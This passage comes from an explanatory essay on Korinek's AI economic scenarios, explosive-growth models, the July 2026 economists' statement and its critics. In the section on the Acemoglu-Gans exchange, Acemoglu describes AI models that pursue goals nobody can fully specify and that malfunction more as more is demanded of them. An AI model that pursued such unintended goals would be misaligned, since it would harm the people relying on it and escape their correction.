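For comparison, US growth peaked at 4.7 percent in the dot-com boom. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect, which partly answers the objection that Korinek's 2024 simulations included no case of slow progress. He and his co-authors still don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model, and the median result was close to the substantial scenario. But only 3,259 people answered all five questions the model needs, and public expectations are weak evidence about how fast AI will improve.

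The split between lower pay and lost jobs also depends largely on an assumption about how quickly wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjusted at once, they would fall by 42 percent and hardly anyone would be out of work for long. If they barely adjusted, they would end up slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

The model leaves out recessions and financial turmoil, including the loop in which people who lose their jobs spend less, causing further job losses. It also leaves out political resistance and catastrophes caused by AI. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, noted that three Anthropic researchers had warned of an existential threat the night before her article appeared. The model also omits rapid progress in robotics, which favors workers more than it may seem to. Manual workers do so well in the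 extreme scenario because machines can't do their jobs, but Korinek's 2024 policy paper assumed that capable robots would follow soon after AGI. Korinek and colleagues say robotics is the main reason they stop at 2030.

### The same pay in a much larger economy

Workers as a group earn almost the same in the extreme scenario as they would without AI. If the economy would have produced 100 without AI, 60 would have gone to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. With AI, it produces 132 and workers receive 45 percent, which is still about 60. The owners receive the remaining 72, so they get the entire gain.

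In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Alex Tabarrok (2026), who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, took the result as support for his own argument that workers' share of income can fall without their income falling. He used the model's code to extend the scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a group would need a net transfer only in the modest scenario, presumably because growth there is too slow to make up for their smaller share.

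But the match at 60 depends heavily on one parameter. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent, investors supply 3 percent more of it. When they ran the extreme scenario with a response of only 1 percent, GDP was 21 percent higher and labor's share was 41 percent, so workers received about 50 instead of 60. With unlimited capital at today's return, they would receive about 70. A response of 3 percent is defensible because much of the new capital would be computers, which investors around the world finance and companies can install within a year or two. But it implies more new capital than five years of saving would supply at historical rates. The economists also plan to link the return on capital to economic growth, which they expect could raise the return substantially. If it does, labor's total would probably be lower.

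Although the total is unchanged, a large share of it shifts from cognitive workers to people in other occupations. Cognitive workers would have earned about 37 of the 60, but lower pay and fewer jobs leave them with about 26, and the other workers gain roughly the difference. Compensating cognitive workers for the loss would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues say that transfers on this scale in response to new technology have no precedent, and that American regions hurt by Chinese imports mostly went without compensation.

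Tabarrok considers this too pessimistic. Some of the adjustment happens when an accountant retires and a young person trains as a nurse instead, though he admits that this won't do much by 2030. Governments could also tax consumption instead of labor, which is the first stage of Korinek and Lockwood's plan. If workers account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar of tax shifted from labor to consumption saves workers 55 cents. Tabarrok adds that governments have paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slave owners about 5 percent of GDP after abolition.

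Both sums fall well short of 9 percent, and neither was a permanent commitment. Britain's payment is an especially awkward precedent because the money went to the owners, not to the people who had done the work. The tax change would help both an electrician whose pay has risen by a third and an accountant whose pay has fallen, but not people with no wage to tax. Tabarrok accepts that the unemployed would still need payments.

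Compensating workers could be harder if the technology is less impressive. In one variant, AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as thoroughly as in the extreme one, while capital responds slowly. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would take 84 percent of the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so," meaning they are cheap enough to replace people but not good enough to make the economy much richer.

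The model is too optimistic about individual workers. In the model, everyone within a group earns the same, so a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns a third more than programmers or electricians would have earned without AI, and counts as a winner. In the studies of real layoffs that Korinek and colleagues cite, people who found new jobs lost 10 to 20 percent of their pay, and those who changed occupation lost the most.

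### When AI does the AI research

In the September model, new ideas from research add less than 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek reached a far more dramatic conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 NBER paper with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden on the conditions under which growth keeps accelerating.

Two feedback loops raise growth. Better AI does more research, including research on AI software and chips, which produces still better AI. Higher output also funds more computers, which run more AI researchers. But ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh this growing difficulty.

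Suppose that AI's abilities double in two years and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Economists call that endpoint a singularity. A real economy would run into physical limits first, but it could change enormously before reaching them. If each doubling took longer than the one before, growth would slow.

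In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that the simple version of the test needs only today's labor share, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI automates. If AI automates the same share of tasks everywhere, 13 percent is enough for explosive growth and 8 percent doubles the growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in ordinary production, because chip research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns.

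In the extreme scenario of the September model, AI automates 27 percent of the work, about twice that threshold, without setting off an explosion. Unlike the growth model, the September model takes AI's abilities as given, so research cannot improve them. It also treats tasks as complements, so slow human work holds back everything else. The simple version of the growth model rules out such bottlenecks by letting plentiful AI work make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues believe bottlenecks are important, but they show that AI can overcome them if it takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast that happens, which neither paper measures. Korinek and colleagues call their small research effect "likely a lower bound."

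Korinek told Cole that fully automating AI research could bring a growth explosion "within as little as three years." The NBER abstract gives six years, for a case in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The column describes the six-year estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation that assumes no bottlenecks, and adds that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach explosive growth. Korinek may have had a faster case in mind, but six years, with those conditions, is the figure to cite.

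### Working for a company that sells AI

When Korinek joined the council in 2025, he thought unpaid work would protect his independence. By that standard, he gave up some of the protection when he became an employee less than a year later. Anthropic also has an official position on the question he studies. When it announced the Institute, it called the view that AI development is accelerating one of its "core convictions" and predicted far more dramatic progress within two years.

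The public is much more divided. In the survey that Korinek and colleagues ran for the September model, 39 percent of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 percent said it never would be. Someone who works at a company with Anthropic's outlook could come to see the extreme scenario as ordinary without any pressure from management. Korinek expected very powerful AI long before he worked there, but Anthropic is probably a poor place to have that belief challenged.

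The company also has commercial and political uses for the work. Investors and customers will pay more for AI if they expect it to do much of the world's office work. In a policy document, Anthropic cites Korinek and Suh's scenarios for the possibility that output doubles while wages collapse, and argues that the central challenge is to share the gains. In *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the September model, Anthropic says the model will inform the policies it proposes.

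In return, Korinek gets data, as Anthropic promises that the Institute will draw on information that only the builders of frontier AI have. The September model uses records of Claude conversations to estimate that AI already affects about 14 percent of work. It takes its starting point for the automation share from the Economic Index, where about half of the use of Claude's chat service looks like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use by software that connects to Claude directly. Conversations with Claude also imply that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they bring to it. Korinek and his colleagues did not use that figure, which was the most favorable to Anthropic, and started instead from gains of 35 to 57 percent, in line with field trials.

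The scenarios don't seem to draw on early knowledge of unreleased models. They diverge because the economists assumed different values for 2030, which they chose partly by using published ratings of what language models can do. Outsiders can therefore check the reasoning, but they learn little from it that required a colleague inside the company.

The disclaimers are only partly reassuring. In *Transformative AI*, the slides for a Bank of England keynote in June 2026, Korinek (2026) stated that the views were his own and came from research at Virginia. That is reasonable for the talk, and the growth explosion paper also dates from his time at the university. The September paper has a similar disclaimer about its authors' views, but Anthropic presents the model as the work of its own economics team and credits Clark with "direction throughout."

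Outside review had more influence. Eighteen economists read a draft, including Acemoglu, Autor, Ben Jones, and Restrepo from the advisory council. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several told the team that AI could raise the return on capital, and several said that wages in exposed and unexposed occupations could diverge. The team added both effects, which made the results worse for office workers. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but it would be 30 percent higher if the return on capital were held fixed. The team's willingness to make this change suggests that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity.

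Some of the reviewers' objections remain open. Some reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario already understates the data, and more than one thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic lists these criticisms without saying which economist made each one.

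The best safeguard is that the assumptions and equations are public. Tabarrok could rerun the model over ten years, and a skeptic can replace any number and see what changes. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two would show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains were growing. The Census Bureau surveys how many firms use AI, and other official statistics cover jobs and wages. But the model's measure of how much work AI affects comes from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders still have to rely on the company for that measure.

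## The economists' statement of July 2026 and the skeptics

On July 13, 2026, Korinek and three other economists published "We Must Act Now," an open letter about AI's effect on the economy. His co-organizers were Brynjolfsson and Agrawal, his partners on the research agenda, and Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In their press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), they counted more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the list had nearly 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

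### What a signature commits someone to

The four-sentence letter states that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. It could put many people out of work and could greatly raise living standards. The letter calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand transformative AI and to build the institutions needed to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society."

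Because the first three sentences rely on "may" and "could," an economist who gives the transformation a 5 percent chance can sign them as easily as one who gives it 90 percent. The last sentence is stronger, because anyone who signs it accepts that preparation should begin before the evidence is conclusive, and that people can and should influence the kind of AI that companies build. But it mentions no law, tax or agency, so a signatory could support or oppose Korinek and Lockwood's tax plan.

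The wording attracted signatories who disagree on much else. Axios noted that they included Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right. The Decoder also listed Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, and Stiglitz, whose plans for redistribution Cowen had questioned in his 2019 chapter. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed.

The most surprising signatories were Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize and had long played down fears about AI and jobs. Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times* that there had been "a notable change in the profession" (The Next Web, *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*, 2026). The press release quotes Acemoglu as a signatory, but he had also helped revise the text. In a post that the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in *Why I Didn't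 Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026), Acemoglu wrote that he did not feel he "could sign the initial version" and that he had been arguing for steering AI for over a decade. His signature is therefore weaker evidence that he changed his mind than it first appears.

Korinek's comment in the release was bolder than the letter. He said that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years." In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) also credited him with saying that economists "are driving in the fog," but in the release that quote is Cunningham's.

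### Economists who refused

Andrew McAfee of MIT, who has written about technology with his friend Brynjolfsson for 15 years, declined Brynjolfsson's request to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), McAfee said he would have replaced "may" with a stronger word, because he thinks AI is likely to become radically more powerful. He objected to the call for steering, which he considers a commitment to regulate before anyone knows what the harms will be. His rewritten version instead calls for leaders to build the capacity to respond quickly. McAfee is confident about AI, yet he refused to sign a letter that the more doubtful Acemoglu helped write, so the list of signatories probably reflects economists' attitudes to intervention more than their forecasts.

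John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made the free-market case more bluntly. He wrote on X that he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and said that the policymakers who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

Smith also warned that if the organizers later publish specific policies, people will associate those policies with everyone who signed the vague version. Smith further argued that steering is close to impossible, because inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. For example, Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, and hospitals then hired more of them. This is a good argument against a committee that picks inventions for their effect on jobs. The argument is much weaker against taxes and transfers, which make up most of Korinek's own proposals, because a government can compensate workers after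 it sees who has lost.

Smith also doubted that there was any emergency, because employment rates for Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about the same as before ChatGPT. But in Brynjolfsson's data on 4.6 million workers, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, according to The Next Web. Both can be true if young people who would have become programmers are finding other work, in which case the overall employment rate is a poor early warning.

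The economic historian Brad DeLong, who reposted Smith's essay on his own blog, also suspected that the statement was vague but thought he might have signed it if asked. He considered it possible, though unproven, that AI would compress the kind of upheaval that has usually taken about 30 years into 10.

The political scientist Dave Karpf argued in *On the Strategic Function of Anodyne Statements* that the statement's vagueness served a purpose. Hardly any academic economist could disagree with it, he argued, and it was useful because it combined an alarming title with famous names, including known skeptics. In his view, the AI industry benefits from a steady supply of such news. The chief economists' signatures give this some support, but Cochrane, McAfee and Smith objected strongly to the statement's last sentence, so it was less bland than Karpf suggests.

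None of the four organizers seems to have answered these critics directly. Korinek came closest when he said in the release that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." That is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't help anyone choose between McAfee's preparations and Acemoglu's.

### Acemoglu on the size and direction of the gains

When Korinek hosted Acemoglu at an event in April 2024, he called Acemoglu's research on automation "a particularly important inspiration" (Brookings transcript, 2024). Both use task-based models, but Acemoglu drew a far more modest conclusion from his.

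Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. He used Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result under which the economy-wide gain is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

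MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) explains where the inputs came from. About 20 percent of American job tasks were exposed to AI, and a study of computer vision suggested that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of such tasks within ten years. That leaves about 4.6 percent of tasks. Early experiments put the saving in labor costs at 27 percent, or about 14.4 percent of total costs, since labor is only a little over half of them. The result is

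0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

Acemoglu's low estimate is due more to his inputs than to the formula. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and reached a very different answer, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out. Their median estimate was about 0.7 percentage points a year, which is as much each year as Acemoglu expected over a whole decade. Korinek and his colleagues at Anthropic also start with a similar multiplication, but their middle scenario uses larger inputs, so its initial productivity gain is about five times Acemoglu's and arrives by 2030.

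Acemoglu's inputs came from AI models that are now several generations old, so his figure is best treated as a historical estimate. The formula also works best for small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster science, the main sources of growth in the scenarios that interest Korinek.

Acemoglu still doubts that the gains will be large soon. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that AI needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding. Employment in customer service, an obvious target for chatbots, had barely changed. But he has become more worried about what would happen if he were wrong. He told the *New York Times* that it "would be really disruptive" if AI did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster.

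By the autumn, Acemoglu was writing mostly about the direction of AI development. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects questions he posted in early October, with replies by Joshua Gans, an economist who often writes with Agrawal. Acemoglu argued that AI companies may be producing "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. In his view, their models optimize for goals that nobody can fully specify, so the models become more likely to malfunction as people demand more of them. According to Gans, Acemoglu would confine AI to safe domains and handle it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool.

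Gans replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is what people who work on AI safety have long feared. He also thought that confinement would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few insiders. He wrote that societies have learned to live with distorted people and can learn to manage distorted AI as problems appear. Gans admitted to a bias because he has an interest in an AI startup. His approach works for mistakes that people can notice and correct, but much less well for sudden or irreversible ones.

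Acemoglu also agreed in the exchange that AI is "potentially very important and transformative," and he used this to argue for democratic control. If AI will change every part of life, he wrote, voters should have a say in its direction, rather than experts and companies deciding it alone.

### Moll and Imas on speed

Ben Moll of the London School of Economics and Alex Imas accept much more of the technologists' case than Acemoglu does. Imas, a behavioral economist from the University of Chicago, now works at Google DeepMind, so Anthropic is not the only lab hiring economists to study this subject, and a lab's economist can publish a skeptical view of growth.

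In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline, compared with current American growth of about 2 percent.

They recommend thinking first about levels of income, then about the growth rates needed to reach them. For people to be twice as rich in 15 years, growth would have to average only 4.7 percent a year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent for the next ten. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people 10 times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30.

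Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once. The first is that automation is fast and reaches the whole economy. AI can write software in minutes, but a hospital or a building firm may take years to reorganize around it.

They also assume, in the explosive case, that people keep spending heavily on what machines produce. This is less likely than it sounds, because automated goods become cheap. If output of automated goods grows by 30 percent a year and output of everything else by 2 percent, the economy grows by about 16 percent when half of all spending goes on automated goods. If that share falls to a tenth, because people spend their money on personal care, live performances and scarce materials instead, growth drops below 5 percent, even though the machines are improving as quickly as before.

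Someone must also buy the extra output, and firms must be willing to invest in producing it. AI-enabled cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Finally, AI must automate research and make technology advance explosively, which Ben Jones's work on bottlenecks gives some reason to doubt.

If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of being true and all were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only about 17 percent. The combined chance would be higher than that because the assumptions are linked. For example, AI that could run a laboratory could probably automate a lot of other work too.

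Growth theory offers a good reply to some of this, as Moll and Imas themselves acknowledge. The standard models do not limit growth to single digits. Extra machines normally add less and less output because there are too few workers to run them. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit weakens or disappears, and the economy can use its output to build more machines. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year without any automation of research, so the fifth assumption does not seem strictly necessary. Korinek also suggests that AI systems might use most output to build more AI systems. This answers the question of who would buy the output, since GDP counts such investment as well as consumption.

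In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a model from the research group Epoch AI, in which growth accelerates more easily than they had expected. But these replies are better at showing that an explosion is possible than at showing when it would start. Korinek and Suh take the speed of automation as given, while Moll and Imas are skeptical about how fast companies will automate real work.

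Moll and Imas are closer to Korinek about the next few years than the title of their essay implies. In Korinek's middle scenario at Anthropic, the economy grows by 5.4 percent a year in 2030, only slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline. They disagree with him mainly about how seriously to take his extreme scenario, in which growth is 15.4 percent.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

Moll has put money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms of the bet, which he proposed on X in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The bet measures growth from that peak, which must be at least a year old, rather than from the same quarter a year earlier, so that a rebound from a recession does not count.

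The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. On the other side, Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000. Korinek is not a party. With $60,000 against $240,000, the fast-growth side breaks even when the probability p satisfies

p × 240,000 = (1 − p) × 60,000,

which gives 20 percent. Somebody who thinks the chance is 25 percent should therefore take the bet, while expecting to lose it three times out of four.

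Even so, 20 percent is only a rough guide to what the bettors believe. If the fast-growth side wins, most people might be much richer by then, and an extra $100,000 would matter less. Albanie and Cohen may therefore have wanted a probability higher than 20 percent before accepting. MacAskill's position is different because, if he wins, Moll would pay a charity that works on AI risks.

The bet's threshold is also well above 10 percent. If growth reached 12 percent, Moll would win the bet despite being wrong about double-digit growth. Korinek's extreme scenario would come very close to the threshold, since its 15.4 percent is growth in total GDP and growth per person would be slightly lower.

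### Studying AGI without expecting it soon

A month before the statement, the *Wall Street Journal* asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect jobs. Half expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which reproduces a summary from the newsletter Platformer. MIT Stone Center's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) notes that Acemoglu and David Autor were on the panel. Sixteen hand-picked people are a very small sample, and the question was about jobs, not AGI. But if most leading economists expected AGI within a few years, it would be hard to explain why half the panel expected no net change.

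Businesses similarly report small effects so far but expect larger ones. In a survey of 6,000 executives by Nick Bloom and colleagues, which Princeton (2026) summarized in February, about 70 percent of firms used AI. The executives reported little effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three, which would be a large change by ordinary standards but a small one by Korinek's.

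Forecasts differ so widely that a single number for "what economists think" would be misleading. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares estimates that range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. The comparison includes Acemoglu's 2024 paper and Korinek and Suh's paper, although the latter was not a forecast.

Cunningham, who helped organize the statement, had earlier charted many of these predictions. Almost all economists put AI's effect on growth below 3 percent a year, while people in the AI industry expected much more, in some cases 30 percent. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), an essay by a self-described skeptic, uses the chart to examine why years of debate have brought the two groups no closer.

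The essay's best evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and 80 AI experts estimated how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median forecast was 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. Participants had incentives to explain their reasoning and to understand the other side. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' had not changed. In a follow-up study, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours studying their opponents' arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

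The writer thinks that the arguments on both sides are weak, and that people therefore sensibly stay close to the beliefs they started with. In recent growth-model simulations by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, for example, growth passes 20 percent and keeps accelerating under some assumptions but continues as usual under others. A reader who already expects slow change can accept every equation and still choose the slow case.

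The same is true of Korinek's scenarios, so an economist can work on AGI without changing their forecast. Acemoglu could review the Anthropic model, sign the statement and call AI potentially transformative while doubting that AGI was close.
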